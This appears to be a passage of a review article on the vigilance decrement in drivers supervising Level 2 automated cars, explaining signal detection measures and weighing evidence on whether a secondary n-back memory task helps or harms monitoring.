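# Secondary mental tasks, such as the n-back, as a way to keep people attentive while they monitor automation

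## Monitoring automation, the vigilance decrement and the n-back task

Many machines now run themselves most of the time while a person monitors them. A partly automated car, for example, steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches for situations it cannot handle. Air traffic controllers and security staff who watch camera screens do similar work. People get worse at monitoring as the minutes pass. Researchers have proposed giving them a secondary mental task, which may keep them attentive by giving them something to think about. A common candidate is the n-back task, in which a person hears or sees a series of items and must repeat or recognise the one that came n steps earlier. Researchers disagree about whether this helps, and many of them use the same task to distract drivers on purpose.

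### What the driver still has to do

SAE International, which writes standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels. In *Underload on the Road*, a review of how to measure attention in automated driving, McWilliams and Ward (2021) distinguish the levels by who drives, who watches the road and who steps in when something goes wrong.

| Level | Name | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Steps in |
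|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Driver |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System |

At Level 2, partial automation, adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car behind slower traffic, while lane keeping steers between the painted lines. Neither system reliably detects its own failures. If the lines fade or the sensors miss a stopped lorry, there may be no alarm, and the driver has to see the problem and take the wheel. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system also monitors the road, and the driver may look away until it issues a request to take over. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth’s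 clock to the open road*, make the same distinction using a parallel scale from the US government. On that scale, a Level 2 driver must be available at all times, at short notice or none, while a Level 3 driver must be available only occasionally, with a comfortable margin of time. At both levels, the driver's return to manual control is called a takeover.

Researchers use the phrase "partially automated" differently. McWilliams and Ward apply it to Levels 1 to 3. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, uses it only for Level 2. It excludes studies of Level 3 alone because a Level 3 driver need not supervise, which is a good reason, since a Level 2 driver's job consists almost entirely of watching.

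In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which Cabrall and colleagues discuss, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a process turns its operator into a monitor who must take over when things go wrong, but whose manual skill has faded from lack of practice. Automating a car's steering also removes a link between the driver's eyes and hands. Navarro and colleagues compared manual with automatic steering around an obstacle. After taking back the wheel, drivers strayed further sideways and had less time before a collision, according to the summary in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study.

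Better automation does not necessarily make monitoring easier. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that a car is Level 2 because its manufacturer states that a human supervisor is responsible for safety, so a car that drives about as well as a robotaxi can still be Level 2. Its supervisor would go a very long time with nothing to do. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one advanced system on public roads that needed the driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or once every two to four hours at 65 miles an hour.

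IIHS, the American insurers' institute for highway safety, observes that drivers do things they are not supposed to do more often, and for longer, when automation supports them. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reports Morando and colleagues' finding that drivers looked at the road 76% of the time in manual mode and 64% of the time with the automation on. Drivers can also keep looking at the road but stop noticing what is on it, a failure psychologists have studied since the Second World War.

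### Vigilance and its decline

Vigilance means keeping attention on a task over a long period to notice rare, unpredictable events. The British scientist Norman Mackworth, who took the word from the neurologist Henry Head, did the classic research on it. He was concerned with radar operators, who had to watch a screen for long periods for signals that seldom came. For his 1948 paper "The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search", Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a kind of clock. Its single hand moved round in equal steps but occasionally, without warning, took a step of double length. The observer had to report the double steps, and nothing else happened. Mackworth, as quoted by Cabrall and colleagues, described vigilance as "a psychological readiness to perceive and respond", and he thought that a person need not be conscious of it.

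His observers caught fewer of the double steps as the session went on. This is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals or respond more slowly the longer they monitor. McWilliams and Ward conclude from later laboratory work that most of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes and that performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within half an hour of a monotonous task, which is no longer than an ordinary commute.

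Cabrall and colleagues checked how closely driving resembles the clock test. They used the most cited vigilance papers of each decade to list 18 features of the classic vigilance task, such as an isolated observer, rare signals, frequent harmless events and long duration. They then looked for those features in 69 tasks from 39 publications on vigilance in driving. Tasks that consisted of normal driving had on average only 36% of the features, and for another 46% the publications did not give enough detail to tell. Extra detection tasks that people performed while driving had 64%. A Level 2 driver on an empty highway is presumably closer to Mackworth's observer than someone who is steering, but the review is a reason to want evidence from actual cars before assuming that the clock results apply to driving.

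### How researchers score a monitor

A person monitoring automation scores a hit by reporting a real hazard and a miss by failing to report one. Reporting a harmless event as a hazard is a false alarm, and not reporting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate alone is a weak measure of attention, because a driver who brakes at every event will have a perfect one.

Signal detection theory therefore splits performance into two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells real hazards from harmless events. Criterion is how ready he or she is to report one. The usual formulas are

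d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to respond.

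Suppose two drivers press a button whenever a stopped car juts into their lane, and ignore cars that have stopped safely on the shoulder. They each pass 20 dangerous cars and 80 safe ones every half-hour. Both drivers do equally well in the first half-hour, and their hit rates fall by the same amount in the second.

| | Hits (of 20) | Misses | False alarms (of 80) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
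| Both drivers, first half-hour | 18 | 2 | 8 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Driver A, second half-hour | 14 | 6 | 2 | 2.48 | 0.72 |
| Driver B, second half-hour | 14 | 6 | 24 | 1.05 | 0 |

Both drivers now miss six dangerous cars instead of two, but for different reasons. Driver A can still tell the cars apart almost as well as before but wants more evidence before pressing. Driver B has become much worse at seeing which cars are dangerous, while B's criterion has stayed the same. Telling A to press whenever in doubt would recover many of the lost hits, but the same advice to B would mostly produce more false alarms.

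Greenlee and colleagues ran a simulator experiment with a button task of this kind. According to Jalal Eddine and colleagues, performance held steady over time in manual driving, while partial automation brought more false alarms and poorer discrimination, a pattern closer to driver B. In tasks with rapid events and a memory load, researchers have usually attributed the decrement to lost sensitivity, but more recent work suggests that a shift in willingness to respond can look like a loss of sensitivity. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* addresses this possibility. An experiment that reports only hits cannot show which of the two has happened.

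Researchers also ask people how the task felt. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. People usually rate each on a 21-point scale, and the ratings give an overall workload score. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire and its shorter version, the Short Stress State Questionnaire, measure engagement, distress and worry. Participants generally fill them in before and after a drive so that researchers can measure the change. McWilliams and Ward review a simulator experiment with 184 people in which engagement fell over the drive, and fell more among drivers who had used the automation.

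These questionnaires record how people felt after the fact and don't measure vigilance. McWilliams and Ward worry that asking people about their engagement beforehand may change it. Vasta and Biondi warn that self-ratings of workload tend to diverge from bodily measures and responses. The ratings also differ between studies. Banks and Stanton found higher NASA-TLX scores under partial automation than in manual driving among 32 drivers on the road, while Stapel and colleagues found lower scores among 16. When Vasta and Biondi pooled self-ratings, bodily measures and response times from all their studies, they found no significant difference in workload between the two modes. Given these mixed results, it isn't safe to assume that Level 2 drivers feel idle.

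### The decrement on real roads

On-road studies can't practically wait for real emergencies, so they use a stand-in, the detection response task. A signal comes every few seconds, and the driver presses a switch as fast as possible. In *Using the ISO detection response task to measure the cognitive load* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2024), a small device vibrates on the driver's left forearm at irregular intervals of three to five seconds, and the switch is at the right hand. A 20-minute drive contains about 300 vibrations.

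Francesco Biondi and colleagues published the most direct test of the decrement in partly automated cars in 2023. They had 71 people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, each with a Level 2 system. Every participant drove both manually and with the automation on, and Vasta and Biondi give the total driving time as 160 minutes. The researchers divided the responses into eight consecutive time periods. Averaged over the whole drive, response times did not differ between the two modes, but they lengthened from the earlier periods to the later ones, and did so faster under partial automation.

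The 2024 paper gives a manual-driving baseline for this slowing. It probably draws on the same data, since it has the same number of participants and the same four models. Response times grew by roughly 7 milliseconds per period on Interstate 15, which is wide and flat, and by roughly 11 on Interstate 80, which winds through a canyon. The total increase from the first period to the last was 50 to 75 milliseconds. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about two metres in 75 milliseconds. Automation adds to this slowing, but the decrement within a 20-minute drive is gradual. The participants had something to respond to every four seconds, however, and the attention of drivers without such a task may decline more.

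The two papers also differ in how they explain the Volvo's results. Drivers responded most slowly in the Volvo in both, and in 2023 the researchers attributed the differences between cars to the design of their in-vehicle interfaces. In the later paper, responses in the Volvo were slowest even with every assistance system off, at 521 milliseconds against 469 to 480 for the other three cars. There, Biondi and colleagues doubt that the interface fully explains the difference and suggest that the size of the vehicle may change how people drive it. The car-by-car results are therefore weak evidence about which Level 2 system best keeps its driver attentive.

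A deeper problem with these response times is that a slow response can mean a driver has too much to do or too little. The detection response task was first used to measure workload, on the reasoning that busy drivers respond slowly, but researchers studying vigilance treat a slow response as a sign of inattention. Stapel's drivers responded more slowly under partial automation but, on the whole, rated it as less work, which is hard to explain if slow responses always mean a high workload. It helps to exclude other causes of slow responses. In an on-road study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues used the vibration task to gauge how much attention drivers were giving to driving, and did not let them use their phones or do anything else that might distract them.

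Simulator studies mostly agree with the 2023 result. Zhang and colleagues tested 48 drivers and found no overall difference between the modes, but responses were slower under partial automation after 40 minutes. In *Mind the road*, a 2025 experiment with a mobile brain-activity sensor, response times rose slightly over the partly automated drive and stayed about level in the manual one. However, an on-road study by McDonnell and colleagues, which followed 30 drivers over 72 minutes, found that responses were slower under Level 2 overall but became faster over time, and only under Level 2. The 2023 study had more than twice as many drivers, and the simulator evidence supports it, so a vigilance decrement probably does occur on real roads and partial automation probably tends to steepen it, though not every drive will show this.

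### The n-back task

Kirchner (1958), *Age differences in short-term retention of rapidly changing information*, used an early form of the proposed remedy, the n-back task, to compare younger and older adults. It used positions in space instead of letters, and the older adults did worse. The n-back has since become a standard tool for studying working memory, the small store in which people hold and rearrange information for a few seconds.

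In the n-back task, a person hears a series of letters, such as B, F, F, R, F, R, one at a time and presses a button when a letter matches the target. In 0-back, the target is a fixed letter, such as F. In 1-back, it is the previous letter, and in 2-back, it is the one two places back.

| Step | Letter | 0-back (target F) | 1-back | 2-back | Held in mind after the 2-back step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
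| 1 | B | – | – | – | B |
| 2 | F | Press | – | – | B, F |
| 3 | F | Press | Press | – | F, F (B dropped) |
| 4 | R | – | – | – | F, R (first F dropped) |
| 5 | F | Press | – | Press | R, F (second F dropped) |
| 6 | R | – | – | Press | F, R (first R dropped) |

In 0-back the person holds one letter in memory for the whole series, and in 1-back they replace it at every step. 2-back takes much more work. At step 5 the person is holding F and R, in that order, when a new F arrives. They must compare it with the older of the two letters, press, drop that older letter, move R into its place and store the new F behind it, all before the next letter comes. Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the F matches the letter just before it and so feels familiar, but the letter two back was B, so the correct response is to do nothing. The person therefore has to remember the order of the recent letters as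 well as which letters they were, and that order changes at every step.

Some researchers ask for recall instead of a button press. The person says aloud the item from n steps back. In a 2-back task with the series above, they stay silent for the first two letters, then say B, F, F, R as the remaining four arrive. They therefore respond to every letter after the first two, whereas in the button version they respond only at a match.

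The pace of the n-back task varies between studies. In *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation*, drivers heard ten letters about 2.5 seconds apart and pressed a button on the steering wheel. They heard digits every 3.5 seconds in *Advancing Cognitive Load Detection in Simulated Driving Scenarios Through Deep Learning*, and every 1.5 seconds in *Young Novice Drivers’ Cognitive Distraction Detection*. The slowest pace gives about 17 items a minute and the fastest 40, so two experiments that both use a "2-back" can put quite different demands on the driver.

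Accuracy on the n-back depends heavily on practice, so a single typical figure would mislead. In *N-back Temporal Stability*, Wheatley, Cooper and colleagues report that ten people who did a spoken n-back during 26 sessions of on-road driving began at about 54% correct and finished at about 93%. Over the same sessions, they responded faster on the detection task and rated their workload lower, so the n-back had also become easier for them. This makes the n-back less suitable as a fixed measure of mental load. It also matters for keeping drivers attentive, because a task that occupies a driver in the first week may hardly do so by the tenth.

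Even so, driving researchers have good reasons to like the n-back. They can change its difficulty by raising or lowering n. A recording can present the items and drivers can answer aloud, leaving their eyes and hands free for driving. The spoken version also has an international standard, and Cooper and Strayer (2019), in *The Auditory N-back Task*, describe it as the primary cognitive reference task in driving research. The n-back reliably increases drivers' cognitive workload. Wittmann, von Janczewski and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analysis of the n-back task while driving*, pooled 20 studies with more than 800 participants and found a moderate to large effect, which was larger in simulators than on real roads.

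Most researchers who give drivers an n-back task want to study the harm it does. *Young Novice Drivers' Cognitive Distraction Detection* is a typical study, in which 36 participants did 1-back and 2-back tasks so that the researchers could train software to recognise a distracted driver. Using the n-back as a remedy makes it an engagement task, which someone monitoring automation does only to stay alert and whose output nobody needs. An engagement task differs from work such as messages or reports, which the person needs or wants to do for its own sake.

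Theories differ on whether a 2-back should help monitors. On the underload account, monitors fail because watching is too dull to hold their attention, so a 2-back should help. On the overload account, watching already uses up limited attention, and a 2-back should leave less of it for monitoring. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether adding such a task helps a monitor notice what matters on the road, and whether the effect depends on the task's difficulty, how often it comes, and whether the monitor has other work to do.

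## The view that idle monitors need a mental task

The underload account holds that monitors fail because their job is too dull. If so, making the job easier would be a mistake, and a driver supervising a partly automated car might do better with something extra to think about. In *Name that tune*, Trumbo, Jones and colleagues make this case for a game in which drivers name songs. They think the mental load that music adds, normally considered a distraction, may be desirable on a monotonous highway with little traffic, because it could make the driver commit more mental resources to driving and so reduce fatigue.

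Naming a song takes effort, but that effort is spent on the song, so supporters of the remedy have to explain why it would make a driver more attentive to the road. Researchers have offered several explanations, which suggest different kinds of task.

### Low arousal and the wandering mind

The simplest explanation concerns arousal, a person's general level of physical and mental activation. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, describe the reasoning that long gaps between important signals provide little stimulation, which lowers a monitor's arousal and, with it, performance. They cite Pattyn and colleagues, who recorded heart rate and breathing during a vigilance task and found that both declined along with performance. If low arousal is the problem, almost any stimulating activity should help, and the n-back has no special advantage over a conversation or a quiz.

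McWilliams and Ward describe the relationship between mental load and performance as an inverted U, with performance best at moderate load and poor when load is very low or very high. A 2-back that gives a bored driver the right amount of load could therefore overload a driver in heavy traffic. The curve also makes the account hard to refute after the fact, because a researcher can explain any benefit by saying the driver was underloaded and any harm by saying the driver was overloaded. A fair test has to establish where the driver is on the curve before adding the task.

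Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, propose a brain mechanism for low arousal. The locus coeruleus, a structure in the brainstem, supplies almost all the norepinephrine in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Its cells fire at a steady background rate and in short bursts when something relevant to the task appears. At a moderate background rate, the bursts stand out and the person stays on the task. When the rate is too high or too low, relevant and irrelevant events produce similar responses, and the person is easily distracted. Other brain regions compare the task's drawbacks with its rewards. As a long watch goes on, the drawbacks grow and the rewards fade. The person's attention then broadens, and they look for something better to do, such as daydreaming.

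Chong and Baldwin link low arousal to small pupils, which they treat as a sign of slow background firing, but elsewhere they write that background firing tends to be high when arousal is low. Their evidence on remedies is more about rewards than mental load. In one experiment they cite, people who earned rewards for good performance did better on a vigilance task and stayed engaged for longer. In another, drivers in manual control who scored points for driving well took longer to tire and were less prone to accidents. If attention lapses because rewards fade, an n-back may be a poor choice, because it is repetitive and nobody needs its output. Rewarding the driver for watching the road would address the problem more directly.

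A related explanation is the mindlessness theory. According to Mishler and Chen, its proponents hold that people have an internal ability to supervise their attention, which weakens when few outside events require it. The person monitoring then works absent-mindedly and misses a signal. An occasional question that needs a deliberate answer might break this routine. According to the mind-wandering hypothesis, attention also shifts to thoughts unrelated to the task, perhaps partly to ward off boredom, as McWilliams and Ward suggest.

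The best argument for the n-back is that it reduces mind wandering, since a driver keeping up with a 2-back has little attention left for daydreaming. But the letters in a 2-back are also unrelated to the road. Replacing a daydream with a 2-back helps the driver only if the 2-back is less absorbing or easier to drop when something happens ahead.

### Passive fatigue

Desmond and Hancock, in *Active and passive fatigue states* (2001), distinguished two kinds of fatigue that a task can cause. Active fatigue comes from continuous adjustment, such as steering and braking in traffic. Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do, rather than from lack of sleep or hard work. They wrote that it develops over hours of "doing what appears to be nothing at all", and expected automation to shift drivers from active to passive fatigue.

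In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, Saxby, Matthews and colleagues produced both kinds of fatigue in the laboratory. In their first study, 108 students drove a simulator for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. One group had to correct constantly for gusts of wind, a second drove normally, and a third sat in a fully automated car and watched for a red diamond on the screen to turn into an arrow, the signal that the automation had failed, which never came. The automation group became much less engaged and found the drive less challenging, while the wind group felt distressed and overloaded.

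A second study, with 168 students, added an emergency. Passive fatigue slowed drivers' braking and steering and made a crash more likely. The wind group had worked harder and felt more distressed, but its emergency responses did not slow. This is the best evidence for the underload account because it links too little activity to worse driving in an emergency, after drives of half an hour or less.

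Saxby and colleagues also describe an earlier simulator study by Matthews and Desmond. Tired drivers steered less accurately on straight roads but not on bends, where they had more to do. On the straights they also made fewer small steering corrections, probably because they judged the road to be easy and reduced their effort. Saxby and colleagues conclude that cutting workload may relieve only active fatigue, and that passive fatigue needs a different remedy.

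Extra demand therefore seems to protect drivers, but in both cases the demand came from driving. Wind and bends make a driver watch the road and respond to it, which a spoken 2-back does not. Researchers also disagree about what passive fatigue is. Saxby and colleagues associate it with disengagement, which an added task might reverse. McWilliams and Ward define it as attentional resources running down during an undemanding task, and if they are right, a 2-back could use up what remains.

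### Attention that shrinks to fit the job

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton argue that a driver's attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low, so a sudden emergency can overwhelm a driver who would ordinarily have coped with it. They call this malleable attentional resources theory. They expect gradual increases in demand to help, because capacity would have grown before the emergency came. Most theories of attention instead treat capacity as fixed, at least over the length of a drive. If that were right, an underloaded driver would have capacity to spare and should respond well in an emergency.

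To measure capacity, they compared what drivers achieved on a secondary task with how long they looked at it:

attention ratio = correct responses ÷ total time spent looking at the task

Suppose a driver in manual control gives 30 correct answers on a secondary task while looking at it for 60 seconds, a ratio of 0.5 per second. With the automation on, the same driver gives 40 correct answers but looks for 100 seconds, so the ratio falls to 0.4. Young and Stanton would interpret the lower ratio as reduced capacity. In their 2001 experiment, capacity measured this way rose and fell with mental workload. But a driver with time to spare may simply look at the task for longer than necessary, which would lower the ratio without any loss of capacity.

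Even if the theory is right, it supports the remedy only if the driver drops the added task in time when an emergency occurs. To use invented numbers, suppose supervising the car takes 20 units of attention, the driver's capacity has shrunk to 30, and an emergency needs 50, so the driver can't cope. Now add a 2-back that takes 30 units, and let capacity grow to 60. A driver who drops the 2-back at once has all 60 units for the emergency, which is enough. A driver who keeps doing it has only 30 left for the road, the same as before. To drop the task in time, the driver must first notice the emergency, and a Level 2 car may give no alarm.

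### What monitors' eyes, brains and ratings show

The monitoring experiments offer good evidence that drivers become drowsy and disengaged, but weaker evidence that they miss hazards as a result. Körber and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (2015), had 20 people supervise a simulated, partly automated car on a six-lane highway for 42.5 minutes. The drivers' blinks and pupils changed over the drive, and their minds wandered more, but their reactions did not slow significantly. Chong and Baldwin mention a general trend towards slower reactions in this study, but with 20 people it could easily be due to chance.

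*Mind the road* shows a similar gap. In the simulator, its 28 participants spent one hour driving manually at night and another hour monitoring a partly automated car, and pressed a button whenever a parked car stuck out into their lane. Their eyes were closed two to three times as much when they monitored as when they drove. They also had more power in the alpha band of brain activity, which researchers associate with reduced attention to the outside world. But their accuracy in judging the parked cars was nearly the same, at 98.78% when monitoring and 98.89% when driving.

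The researchers suspect that the parked cars were too easy to judge, since each one stayed in view for 3.5 seconds. The task may also have kept the monitors alert, because a car appeared every four to six seconds. Not all of the brain recordings support the underload account either. Beta power was higher during monitoring too, and the researchers describe rising beta in the frontal part of the brain as a sign of the effort needed to stay vigilant, which would mean that monitoring was hard work.

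In *Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), nine experienced test drivers used Autopilot in a Tesla Model S. Each made two motorway drives of about 32 minutes behind a lead car, and on one of them had to press a button at every bridge they went under. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings averaged 19% of the maximum, falling from 21% on the first drive to 16% on the second, and their average heart rate fell from 71 to 66 beats a minute. They detected 88% of the bridges, although one driver detected fewer than half.

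These drivers reported little work, as the underload account requires, but it is much less clear whether they were too idle to monitor well. The study had no manual drive for comparison, and with so few participants, Heikoop and colleagues did not run significance tests. Bridges are also a poor substitute for hazards, because the drivers passed about 50 in half an hour, could see them coming and had little reason to care about them. As Heikoop and colleagues suggest, some drivers may have missed bridges because they gave priority to traffic, which a good supervisor should do.

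How idle monitors are also depends on their experience and the road. In Stapel's on-road study, according to Heikoop and colleagues, drivers used to the Tesla rated their workload at 10% on an empty highway, while newcomers rated it at 43% on a busy city ring road. Greenlee and colleagues found in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) that even simulated monitoring could be demanding and distressing for drivers. A fixed n-back task would therefore give extra work to drivers who are already busy as well as to those who are bored.

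An n-back moves drivers' reported workload away from the low end of the scale. In a simulator study by Petermeijer and colleagues, which Heikoop and colleagues include in a table of earlier results, 18 people rated the workload of automated driving at 22% without an n-back and 36% with one. These ratings don't measure whether drivers would notice a stopped lorry.

### Experiments in which an added task helped

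Most of the direct evidence that an extra task helps comes from people who were driving manually. In *Effects of rest and secondary task on simulated truck-driving task performance* (1985), Drory had 60 truck drivers from a mining company operate a simulator for seven hours, varying how much rest they had and whether they did an extra task. Drivers who reported the odometer reading aloud every 15 minutes drove significantly better than those without an extra task. A second vigilance task had less effect.

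The men who did the voice task also felt more tired. An extra half-hour of rest did the opposite, reducing reported fatigue without improving performance. How fresh a driver feels is therefore a poor guide to whether a remedy has worked. The added fatigue is also hard to explain with the simplest arousal theory, under which stimulation should make drivers feel more awake. The voice task may have tired the men by making them try harder.

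Gershon and colleagues (2009) had ten people each make two simulated drives of 140 minutes. On one drive, a game of multiple-choice general knowledge questions began after an hour. The game raised bodily signs of arousal, and Mishler and Chen count the study among those showing a benefit. Comparing each person's two drives makes a sample of ten more informative, but it is still small. The late start also matters, because the drivers had time to become bored before the game began.

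Atchley and Chan (2011) used free word association, in which drivers hear a word and say whatever comes to mind. Drivers who did this during a long simulated drive kept to their lane and controlled the steering better. A follow-up, *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, compared four conditions on a monotonous 90-minute drive: no verbal task, a continuous verbal task, a verbal task late in the drive, and a radio that drivers only listened to. Drivers doing a verbal task at the end of the drive kept to their lane better, and their brain activity showed more alertness, which suggests that the task did more than change how they steered.

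Pop and colleagues (2012) tested the idea with participants who monitored a simulated air traffic control display. Some also had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. According to Mishler and Chen, the clicking task eliminated the vigilance decrement. This experiment is the closest of these to Level 2 driving, because the participants' job was to monitor and the clicking task helped them do it.

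### From steadier steering to noticing hazards

Supporters of adding a mental task would need to show that its benefits for manual drivers carry over to people who monitor automation. They can reasonably argue that a monitor has even less to do than a manual driver and so has more to gain from the task. But most of the evidence concerns steering, which the car does at Level 2, and Mishler and Chen point out that lane keeping is not a suitable measure for drivers of automated cars.

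Better lane keeping after a quiz or word game may not be a sign of general alertness. In the second study by Saxby and colleagues, passive fatigue slowed drivers' emergency responses and made crashes more likely, but had no effect on the measure of vehicle control. Better control therefore does not prove that drivers' emergency responses have recovered.

In a study of automated driving that Mishler and Chen also describe, Miller and colleagues (2015) found that people who read or watched videos were less likely to become drowsy than people who only supervised the car. But Miller's team judged drowsiness from yawns and eye closures, and gave drivers 20 seconds' warning before they had to take control. A driver absorbed in a video may be awake and still miss a hazard that comes without warning. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles*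 leaves open whether interesting tasks would keep drivers alert or distract them from preparing to take control.

The kind of task also matters, and none of the helpful tasks was an n-back. A driver can answer a quiz question and then forget it, and word association requires no list in memory. Mishler and Chen note that most of the tasks that helped were occasional and did not overlap with monitoring. A continuous 2-back occupies memory and overlaps with monitoring the whole time it runs.

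The air traffic experiment avoids the problem with steering, but its added task was also unlike an n-back. A controller has to find an aircraft on the display to click on it, so the task directs attention to what the controller is supposed to monitor. The benefit may have come from that extra looking rather than from having more to think about, and a driver can do a spoken 2-back perfectly without looking at the road.

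## The view that a memory task takes attention away from monitoring

According to the overload account, monitoring is already hard work, so a driver who does a 2-back while supervising a car has two demanding jobs. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) report that Joel Warm, a psychologist who studied vigilance, expected automation to make a vigilance decrement more likely however good the displays were. If Warm was right that overload is the cause, an n-back adds to a workload that should be reduced.

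### Attention as a limited supply

Resource theory, the leading version of the overload account, treats attention as a supply that people use up and slowly replenish. Watching takes effort even when nothing goes wrong, because the person monitoring has to examine each event and decide whether it matters. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009), in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, attribute the vigilance decrement to people using up attention faster than they can replenish it.

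A simple equation shows what this implies for an added task:

attention left after t minutes = starting supply − (use per minute − recovery per minute) × t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person monitoring automation starts with 100 units of attention, uses 6 a minute and recovers 4. After 20 minutes, 60 units remain. A 2-back that uses another 3 units a minute raises the net loss from 2 to 5, so none remain after 20 minutes. The added task should make the decline steeper. It should also do some harm from the first minute, because attention given to the letters is not available for the road. Some experiments have found only the immediate harm, which supports the theory less strongly than finding both effects would.

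Nobody has a unit for measuring attention. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) acknowledges that critics routinely call resource theory circular, because worse performance is both the evidence that resources have run out and what their running out is supposed to explain. To avoid this circularity, the theory needs a measure of resources other than performance, and Warm and colleagues propose blood flow in the brain.

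They describe an experiment in which Mayleben and colleagues used an ultrasound sensor to track the speed of blood in a main artery on each side of the brain. People watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. Some had to report when one line was taller than the other. Others had to report when both lines were taller than usual, which required remembering the usual length. Detections and blood flow fell together over the session, and blood flow was higher overall in the version that needed memory. A control group looked at the same display with nothing to detect, and their blood flow stayed level.

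The control group shows that half an hour in front of a dull screen does not by itself slow blood flow. But blood flow would presumably also slow in people who gradually stopped trying, and the control group had no task to give up on. The experiment links the decrement to a fall in mental activity without showing whether the monitors became unable or unwilling to keep up the effort.

### Where a spoken 2-back competes with the road

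Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, argues that people have several partly separate attentional resources. If they had only one, any added task would compete with monitoring to the extent that it was difficult. In his model, perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out a response. Spatial and verbal material also use different resources, as do sight and hearing. He later divided sight into focal vision, used to recognise objects and read text, and ambient vision, used to sense movement and stay in lane while driving.

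Wickens gives a rough formula for how much two tasks will interfere:

interference = demand of first task + demand of second task + number of dimensions on which they use the same resource

Demand is 0 for a task so practised that it is automatic, 1 for an easy task and 2 for a difficult one. With four dimensions, the total runs from 0 to 8. The table applies the formula to a driver watching for hazards and scores the watching as easy, which favours the n-back.

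| Task added to watching the road | Demand (watching + task) | Resources in common | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-back with spoken letters | 1 + 1 | Perceiving and thinking | 3 |
| 2-back with spoken letters | 1 + 2 | Perceiving and thinking | 4 |
| 2-back with letters on a dashboard screen | 1 + 2 | Perceiving and thinking, sight, focal vision | 6 |
| 2-back with positions on a dashboard screen | 1 + 2 | All of these, and spatial material | 7 |

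A spoken 2-back scores much better than one on a screen because the driver can keep looking at the road and the task is verbal rather than spatial. It still competes with monitoring for central processing, including working memory. A driver who sees a car edging out of a side road has to judge whether it will stop, remember the cyclist it has just hidden, and decide whether the automation has detected either of them. The 2-back also requires the driver to remember, compare and decide at every letter. Wickens also warns that tasks using different senses do not combine perfectly, since hearing and sight share some perceptual resources.

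Competition for central processing can affect what people see. In *Executive Load Induces Inattentional Blindness* (Fougnie and Marois, 2007), people held letters in memory while an unexpected object appeared on a screen. They were more likely to miss the object when they had to put the letters in alphabetical order than when they only had to remember them. A 2-back also requires people to rework what they hold in memory at every step. A driver doing one can therefore be more likely to miss something on the road, even while watching the road.

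Wickens and his colleague Horrey tested a version of the formula in a driving simulator, using three levels of road difficulty and three ways of presenting an added task. Across the nine combinations, the formula accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the added task impaired responses to unexpected hazards. That fit is less impressive than it sounds, because it is based on only nine averages. The formula predicted lane keeping badly, partly because drivers prioritized steering over other things. If drivers prioritize steering, that is another reason not to treat steady lane keeping as a sign of good hazard detection.

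The formula predicts which of two task combinations will interfere more, but not whether either is acceptable. Wickens adds that the division into separate resources matters mainly once the combined tasks exceed what a person can handle. Someone with plenty of spare capacity might do a 2-back and watch the road without doing worse at either. Supporters and opponents of the remedy disagree mostly about whether people monitoring automation have that spare capacity, and experiments on monitoring have to settle that question.

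### Harder monitoring, poorer detection

The overload account's main evidence from driving is *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, in which Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people monitor a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards the automation would miss. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on. False alarms stayed level, so the drivers had not simply become more reluctant to respond.

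That experiment established a decrement but not its cause. In a 2019 follow-up, the team varied how hard the monitoring was. Sixty people supervised a car travelling at 60 miles an hour on a straight, foggy road. Cars waited at the junctions, and participants had to press a button if one stuck out about 38 centimetres into their lane. Each car was visible for only a third of a second, and about one in 19 was dangerous.

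A car appeared every two seconds for half the participants and every four seconds for the other half. In each half, the cars alternated between left and right for some participants and appeared on an unpredictable side for others. More cars and less predictability should have helped if boredom were the problem and hurt if overload were.

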